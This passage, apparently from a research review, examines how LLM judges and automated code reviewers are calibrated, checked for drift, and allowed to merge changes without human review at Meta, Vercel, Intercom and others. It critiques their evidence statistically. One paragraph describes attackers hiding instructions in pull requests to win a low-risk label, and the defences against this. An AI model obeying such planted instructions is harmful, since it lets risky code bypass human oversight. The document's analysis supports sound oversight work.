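Engineers had the same difficulty. Two teams independently read the title, summary and patch for 56 tasks, spending about five minutes on each. One team failed to identify 23 of the 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained as incorrect, and the other failed on 22. They also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher had judged explainable, so knowing the outcome may have made those defects easier for the teacher to find. The teams called only 12 and 9 of the 20 correct patches correct, so they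 weren't approving everything. More time or the chance to run the code might have helped, but rewording the prompt can't give the reviewer evidence it doesn't have.

### Filtering unreliable labels

To test whether the teacher removes bad labels, the researchers reversed about a quarter of the labels on 185 changes from an agent that makes Meta's code run faster. The teacher removed 13 of the 24 merged changes that had been relabeled "abandoned", along with 16 of the 73 changes that the team really had abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%, while removing the same number at random would, on average, have left it unchanged.

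This modest improvement came almost entirely from one kind of error. The teacher kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes labeled "merged". A bad change often looks fine to a reader, so the teacher can easily justify a "merged" label. A reviewer trained on such labels could learn to accept more wrong changes. Shahidi and colleagues chose this bias to avoid losing good changes, and they suggest adjusting the teacher's prompt where missed defects matter more.

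On 127 of the tasks with hidden tests, the share of wrong labels fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%. But the teacher did no better on these tasks than a rule that drops every failure, because it dropped 20 of the 27 real failures as well as 19 of the 21 false ones.

With the agent's real labels, the teacher abstained on 60% of changes that people abandoned after code review, 32% of abandoned drafts and 5.5% of merged changes. Reviewers' comments suggest that these abstentions were often justified. Among changes abandoned after review with a stated reason, the comments cited a problem visible in the code for 14 of the 38 on which the teacher abstained, compared with 13 of the other 19. The rest were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity. A high abstention rate can therefore mean either that the labels reflect something other than code quality or that the reviewer needs more information.

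### Recalibrating a deployed reviewer

Meta used AutoRefine to replace the prompt of the reviewer that checks this agent's changes. Engineers had tuned the old prompt on an earlier version of the agent's workflow. The new prompt came from 125 training changes, 19 of which the teacher set aside.

| Changes tested | Merged changes accepted, old and new prompt | Abandoned changes rejected, old and new prompt | π, old and new prompt |
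|---|---|---|---|
| **Current workflow, all 43** | 12/20, 18/20 | 11/23, 12/23 | 0.07, 0.38 |
| **Current workflow, 17 not used to select the prompt** | 6/8, 8/8 | 4/9, 5/9 | 0.16, 0.51 |
| **Older workflow, 16** | 6/8, 5/8 | 6/8, 3/8 | 0.50, −0.02 |

The new prompt met Meta's goal of accepting 90% of the changes that people later merged. It still accepted 11 of the 23 abandoned changes, so it is much better at letting good changes through than at stopping bad ones. That suits a team that wants help sorting drafts before people review them, but it would be a poor basis for merging changes without human review.

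Small samples make all these results uncertain. Eighteen acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%. Of the 43 current changes, 26 were used to select the new prompt. On the other 17, the rise in π from 0.16 to 0.51 amounts to three more correct verdicts, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The researchers also ran each calibration only once, so a second run might produce a better or worse prompt.

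The old prompt still did better on the older changes, getting 12 of 16 verdicts right while the new one got 8. Three optimisation workflows had produced 12 of those 16 changes but only 3 of the 17 current ones. The old prompt probably did better because each prompt suits the kind of work used to tune it. A team whose agent still does both kinds of work should keep some older changes in the validation set.

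### Detecting drift

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use *judge drift* to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it receives change. They tested whether repeated prompt optimisation could correct this drift on streams of 500 human-rated turns from shopping conversations. The mix of ratings changed suddenly partway through each stream.

Every optimised prompt lost some of its advantage over the original, and a few became worse than it. On one type of stream, a method that rewrote only the scoring rules had 58% less error than the original prompt before the change, 12% more immediately afterwards, and 25% less by the end of the stream, after more rewriting. Recalibrating whenever recent errors were high worked better than a fixed schedule in most settings tested. However, the system received an accurate human rating immediately after each case.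 A code reviewer may have to wait weeks for a label, so it would probably recover more slowly.

The judge can also change, for example when a provider updates a model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes regularly running the current judge on a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the items stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests on chatbot answers, this method correctly identified a change of model in all 60 runs. Its statistical test stays valid however often a team checks the results, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

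For a code reviewer, the fixed items would be patches with carefully checked labels. These can't show whether the reviewer performs poorly on a new kind of change, so a team also needs fresh samples. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human check of about 300 explanations from a recommendation service. The sample includes explanations that the judge discarded and favours those for new items, where drift is most likely. During a large trial, the judge stayed within the normal range of human disagreement, but the weekly checks still revealed problems that the agreement score had missed.

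### When the verdict influences the label

Fresh labels are less useful if the people who produce them have seen the reviewer's verdict. A team may abandon a good change because the reviewer rejected it, and the outcome then appears to confirm the rejection.

The reviewer from the original 1,000-change example accepts 80 of 200 wrong changes and rejects 80 of 800 correct ones. Suppose people would judge every change correctly on their own, but follow half of the reviewer's mistakes when they see its verdicts. They then merge 40 of the wrong changes it accepted and abandon 40 of the correct changes it rejected. Measured against these outcomes, the same verdicts give a false acceptance rate of 20% instead of 40% and a false rejection rate of 5% instead of 10%. Recalibrating on these outcomes would also favor a new prompt that repeats the mistakes people followed, because a prompt that avoided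 them would score worse.

To check whether the old prompt's verdicts had contaminated the labels, Shahidi and colleagues looked at when those verdicts became part of the team's workflow. Of the 43 current changes in the evaluation, 36 came before that point, as did all 16 older ones, so the verdicts couldn't have influenced their labels. On those 36, the new prompt accepted 14 of the 15 merged changes, compared with 9 for the old prompt, and π rose from 0.05 to 0.44, so contamination doesn't explain the improvement.

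The reviewer's verdicts could still affect later rounds. After they became part of the workflow, the teacher abstained on 71% of changes abandoned after review and 45% of abandoned drafts, up from 39% and 23%. People may have begun to abandon some changes because of the verdict, even when the code had no visible fault. The agent's work may also have changed, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

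A team can keep some labels independent of the automated reviewer by hiding its verdict on a random sample of changes until a person has decided. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a person and the judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a more senior reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before deciding. If they agree on a label, that label is final, even if it is wrong.

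## Pipelines that merge changes without human review

A wrong acceptance matters most when nobody reads the change afterwards. Meta and several smaller companies now merge some changes on an automated verdict alone. They judge these verdicts by reverts and production incidents, and almost all the published figures come from the companies themselves.

### The gates in Meta's RADAR

Adams and colleagues describe Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the most fully documented of these pipelines. The gates a change must pass depend on who or what wrote it, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

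| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Language model reads each change | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Script with fixed rules** | None | No | Engineers approve the script itself |
| **Script that calls a language model** | P20 | Yes | Engineers approve the script's configuration |
| **Runbook for Meta's coding agent** | P20, or P50 with a good record | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap, denylist |
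| **Person** | P5 by default | Yes | Eligible role, on-call team, no blocked files |

The scripts make the same kind of edit across the whole codebase, such as replacing every use of an old function. Engineers can vet a script once and trust its output if it follows fixed rules, but a script that calls a language model may make each edit differently, so RADAR checks each one. A *runbook* is a stored prompt that RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine work, follows to do one type of job, such as removing unused code. Some code, including open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting law, always needs a human reviewer.

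The next gate is the Diff Risk Score, which *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek et al., 2026) describes. Meta trained a Llama language model on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it was risky or a 0 if it was not. The score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. The P20 threshold admits only changes with scores in the safest 20%, and P50 admits the safest half. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that it relies almost entirely on the language-model reviewer.

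Meta first used the score during code freezes, when a company stops most merges to protect an important event. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), engineers merged more than 10,000 low-risk changes during one freeze in 2024, with "minimal production impact".

A language model then reads the code and compares each part of the change with lists of safe and risky signals. Safe signals include formatting, added tests, extra logging and refactoring that doesn't change behaviour. Risky signals include bugs, security holes, slow code and a review-effort score of 4 or more. RADAR accepts the change only if every part is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report whether that confidence is calibrated.

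Finally, automated checks run on the change. If a bot wrote it, RADAR waits for a set period before merging, and a person can reject it during that time. Changes written by people go through two steps. *Verification* lets the author merge immediately, with human review afterwards. *Approval* applies stricter criteria and cancels that review if the change meets them.

### Permissions that depend on a track record

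RACER has separate permissions for each runbook. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and must have a low revert rate, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore have different permissions if one has a worse history.

Meta caps how many changes each runbook can merge per day, with limits from 10 to 2,000. It raises the cap for runbooks with good records and keeps a denylist of runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Meta also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", because it doesn't want an agent to alter the testing system unsupervised. Engineers can pause automation for any use that triggers an incident.

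The daily cap limits the damage while evidence accumulates, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety for a runbook that merges few changes. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a runbook's changes causes an incident. At 10 changes a day, it merges 600 in 60 days and has a 55% chance of causing no incidents. At 2,000 a day, it would cause about 120 incidents in the same period. By the rule of three, 600 changes without an incident show only that the true rate is probably below 0.5%, while 120,000 would show that it is probably below 0.0025%. Incidents can also take weeks to appear, so the latest part of any 60-day record is incomplete.

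### What Meta's ratios compare

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes at Meta.

The current version of *RADAR* (2026) gives the revert ratio as 1/3 in the abstract, the results section, both tables of safety results and the conclusion, so 1/3 is the figure to use. A beginner's guide to the paper gives 1/13, which may come from an earlier version or a copying error.

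Neither ratio measures what happens when an automated reviewer replaces a person, because RADAR accepts only changes that were likely to be safe anyway. The risk score alone can produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues describe a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) points out that flagging 10% at random would catch about 10% of the changes that cause incidents.

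Suppose 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents. With that threshold, the 10,000 flagged changes cause 60 incidents, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 cause 40, a rate of 0.044%. The flagged group's rate is more than 13 times as high before anyone reviews the code. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours routine edits, so selection could account for much or all of the 50-fold difference. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause.

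The tables also give reverts and incidents "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", but RADAR didn't merge 38% of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, making the revert ratio about 1/2 and the incident ratio about 1/31. But people may have merged some of the remaining changes, in which case the paper's ratios partly describe human decisions. The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, so readers can't separate the two groups.

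#### Moving the threshold

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The beginner's guide claims that the approval rate rose from 25%, but the paper gives no earlier rate, and the 25% may be the old percentile threshold mistaken for an approval rate.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the wider threshold didn't make merging less safe. But the ratios they give for this part of the study are the same 1/3 and 1/50 as before, calculated over all 535,000 changes, so they can't show whether the rates rose after the threshold moved. New automation sources, model updates and rule changes may also have been introduced at about the same time.

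A better test would look only at changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the old threshold excluded from automatic merging and the new one made eligible. If their revert and incident rates stayed the same after the switch, that would be fairly good evidence that relaxing the threshold did little harm. Meta presumably has the data for this comparison.

### Vercel's three phases

The web-hosting company Vercel introduced automatic approval more gradually, in a single repository that receives over 400 pull requests a week. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (April 2026) describes a classifier, built on Google's Gemini, that reads each pull request's title, description and code. The classifier labels changes to areas such as payments, security and infrastructure as HIGH risk, and changes to areas such as styling, documentation and tests as LOW risk.

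The approval depends only on the risk label, although Vercel describes it as an agent reviewing the code. The rollout therefore tests whether low-risk changes can skip human review, and provides little evidence about whether a language model can find bugs. Vercel's classifier defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk, whereas the reviewer in Meta's RADAR must recognise every part of a change as safe.

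In the first phase, the classifier labelled every pull request while people continued to approve them all. Vercel calls this phase silent, though the label appeared in an informational check on the pull request. Engineers spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. In the second phase, the agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment, and engineers could click "Incorrect?" to dispute it. If the classifier was wrong, Vercel added the case to its test set.

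Enforcement began in the third phase. The agent approved LOW-risk changes automatically, while HIGH-risk changes still needed human review. Whatever the classifier's rating, a change to 100 or more files counted as HIGH, and changes to designated parts of the codebase needed human review. Engineers could still ask a colleague to review any change.

The classifier labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes. About one security change in 12 was labelled LOW, though some of those may still have gone to a person under the rule about designated code.

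Attackers might also try to get a LOW label by hiding instructions in a pull request. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and runs three simulated attacks whenever it deploys the system. The classifier can only return a label, so a successful attack can't make it run commands. But an attacker would want a high-risk change to receive the LOW label, so Vercel understates the danger when it says the worst outcome would be the approval of one low-risk change.

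#### The stopping rules

Before the test, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week. (A rollback returns the live service to an earlier version.) It would also end the test if engineers turned against the system.

Fixing these limits in advance made it harder to explain away bad results later, but the revert limit was very loose for low-risk changes. The 1.7% baseline covers all kinds of change, whereas Vercel later found a revert rate of only 0.39% among low-risk changes that people reviewed. The 5.1% limit is 13 times that rate. Even if Vercel applied the limit only to unreviewed changes, 35 of the 671 in the test would have had to be reverted to exceed it.

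The silent phase could have supplied a better baseline, because the classifier was already labelling changes as low-risk while people still had to approve them. With a baseline of 0.39%, a limit of six reverts in 671 changes would have had about a 79% chance of stopping the test if the true revert rate had tripled, and only a 5% chance if the rate had stayed the same.

### Zero reverts in 671 changes

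Vercel's test ended well within its limits, and the company made the system permanent.

| Low-risk changes | Merged | Reverted | Revert rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skipped human review** | 671 | 0 | 0% to 0.6% |
| **Received human review** | 513 | 2 | 0.1% to 1.4% |

These counts are compatible with equal revert rates. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. The counts are also too small to rule out moderate harm from skipping review. For example, the true revert rate could be 0.2% with review and 0.5% without it.

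Vercel didn't randomly assign the 513 reviewed changes it calls a control group. Human review was voluntary, and engineers are more likely to ask for review when they are unsure about a change. The reviewed group may have contained harder or riskier changes, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. But some teams asked for reviews mainly to share knowledge, so the groups might not have differed much.

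Vercel reports that 70% of voluntary reviews contained no comments, which would be about 360 of the 513. The comparison can't show whether a careful review would have prevented problems, because most of the reviewed changes may not have received one.

Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody notices and faults that an engineer fixes with another change. Such fixes are especially likely for low-risk work, since correcting a colour or a sentence is often easier than reverting the whole change. If only a quarter of wrong merges are reverted, Vercel's upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2.3%, or roughly 15 of the 671 changes.

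The one-quarter figure is an assumption, but other evidence suggests that a rate of this size is possible. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests in public projects needed a fix to the merged change within 30 days. Vercel's own reviewers asked for revisions on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that percentage covers the same 1,184 changes, they did so about 11 times, and all 11 would have been among the 513 reviewed changes, a rate of 2.1%. At the same rate, reviewers would have asked for revisions to about 14 of the 671 changes that skipped review.

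Many of those faults could be harmless. A slightly wrong page is unlikely to cause an incident, and a company can reasonably accept a few in return for faster merging. The larger concern is a rare fault that does serious damage but takes months to appear, such as a security hole in a change labelled LOW. Reverts during a short trial are very weak evidence of how large that risk is.

### Intercom compares authors, not approvers

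Intercom, a customer-service software company, goes further than Vercel by having AI agents review the code itself. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves just over 19% of the company's pull requests without human involvement. Separate agents check each change's description, logic, safety and other aspects, and the system does not approve large changes.

In Intercom's pilot of more than 100 pull requests, none of the approved changes was reverted. The sample is too small to show that the revert rate is low, since zero reverts in 100 changes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 pull requests went from writing to production without human involvement, but Intercom does not report how many were reverted.

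Intercom reported a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, compared with 5.39% for backend code written by people. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom uses these figures to argue that automated approval is at least as good as human approval, but they compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it.

Its other figures show why that doesn't follow. Agents do most of the work on 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, but the system approves only 19% without a person. Even if agents wrote all of that 19%, people would have helped approve about four fifths of the agents' pull requests. The low revert rate for AI-written code may therefore mostly reflect code that people approved.

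The remaining human-written changes are probably unusual too. If engineers give agents the routine work and keep the most difficult changes for themselves, the engineers' changes will be reverted more often even if they write better code. To compare approvers, Intercom would need to separate AI-written changes of similar size and risk into those the system approved alone and those a person approved.

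### How good was human review?

The companies argue that automated approval replaces a process that often achieved little. At Vercel, people had approved more than half of pull requests without comment, and 18% of pull requests got a cursory approval in under five minutes. Approval without comment is also common elsewhere. Voss describes a 2024 conference study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests were approved without any review comments.

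A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comments, which will happen often if most changes are correct. People may also write better code when they expect a colleague to read it, a benefit that review comments don't show. Still, a five-minute approval of a substantial change is unlikely to catch much, so automated pipelines shouldn't be held to an ideal standard that human reviewers rarely met.

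Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. That shows human review can fail, but not how often it fails compared with automated review, because when people approve every change, any change that causes an outage must have had human approval.

In Vercel's test, the only rollback tied to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled the change HIGH, and a person reviewed and approved it. Meta offers a similar defence of RADAR. Domain experts examined the production incidents and, as the beginner's guide interprets their findings, judged that human review wouldn't have caught any of them. Such judgements are hard to make fairly after the event, and a reviewer might still occasionally catch this type of fault.

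The stronger argument is that skipping easy reviews leaves people more time for difficult ones. At Vercel, the average reviewer's workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If those extra concerns were valid, the system could make the codebase safer overall, even with a few more faulty low-risk changes getting through. But the new labels may have prompted reviewers to mention security, and Vercel doesn't say how many of the concerns identified real problems.

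### People adapt to the gate

Past merges predict future ones only if the changes remain similar, and automatic approval gives people a reason to alter what they submit. In *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), the chief technology officer of Assembled, a customer-support software company, describes this happening. Two models review each change independently, and a third applies the company's policy, which requires a good description, evidence of testing, and fewer than 1,000 lines.

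Engineers soon began writing their pull requests to fit the automated reviewer's policy. Many of the effects were useful, such as smaller changes and more screenshots of the results. But Wang warns that a loose policy would attract the work that people didn't want examined closely. With a strict policy, engineers try the reviewer twice, get rejected and stop using it, so the team no longer learns which good changes the reviewer is rejecting.

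Assembled found its first policy far too strict. After it relaxed the rules and opened the system to the whole team, automatic approvals reached 43% of merges within three weeks. Reverts stayed at 0.8% per pull request, and reported bugs fell by 27%. Wang cautions that the period was too short to be conclusive, especially since users take time to report bugs. The mix of work had also changed, with 7.5 times as much refactoring as before the company adopted coding agents. The steady revert rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that similar changes are as safe as before.

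*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind, which makes backup software, traces failures back to review decisions. Whenever an incident report or post-mortem mentions a pull request, Rewind's system shows whether the automated reviewer approved it and retrieves the original verdict. A team can then count the failure against the reviewer and examine why it accepted the change. After two weeks of data, Rewind had found no incidents linked to pull requests the reviewer had approved, but one of those weeks was a trial in which the verdicts blocked nothing.

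Rewind required 90% agreement with human reviewers before letting the system approve changes alone. When people also reviewed changes the system had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach if people approve nearly every change. Rewind's reviewer also posted its verdicts even during the trial week, which may have influenced people's decisions.

### What random assignment and audits would add

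A fair test of skipping review would start with changes that have already passed the gate. The pipeline would randomly choose which of them to merge immediately and which to hold for human review, so neither the author's doubts nor the risk score could influence the choice. Any difference between the two groups in later reverts or incidents would then be due to the review or to chance.

Such a test needs many changes because reverts of low-risk work are rare. Each group would need about 6,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%. At around 400 pull requests a week, Vercel would need at least 30 weeks, even if every pull request were low-risk. Meta could run the test much faster. If it had sent one in 50 of RADAR's 331,720 merged changes to a human reviewer instead, it would have had a comparison group of more than 6,600. Production incidents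 are rarer than reverts, so detecting a difference in incident rates would take many more changes.

Meta has already shown that a large company can assign code reviews at random. In a trial on over 15,000 of its riskiest changes, Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned some to receive an additional expert reviewer and a warning before merging. This increased the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The threshold is based on predicted risk, so the result doesn't prove that the changes caused fewer incidents.

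Random assignment wouldn't reveal the faults that reverts miss. If reverts expose a quarter of wrong merges in both groups, the ratio of the groups' error rates will be right, but each rate will appear to be a quarter of its true value. Finding the actual rate requires auditing a random sample of automatically merged changes. If 2.3% of Vercel's unreviewed changes were wrong, a thorough check of 300 should find about seven.

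Some of this checking already happens. Assembled examined its system's approvals daily during the early rollout, and Rewind plans to read a sample of its reviewer's comments every quarter. Neither company has published the share of approvals that such checks found wrong. Meta may have the most useful data, because RADAR's verification step lets people merge their own changes and have a colleague review them afterwards. Those reviews could show how often colleagues find faults in changes that RADAR accepted, including faults that never lead to a revert.
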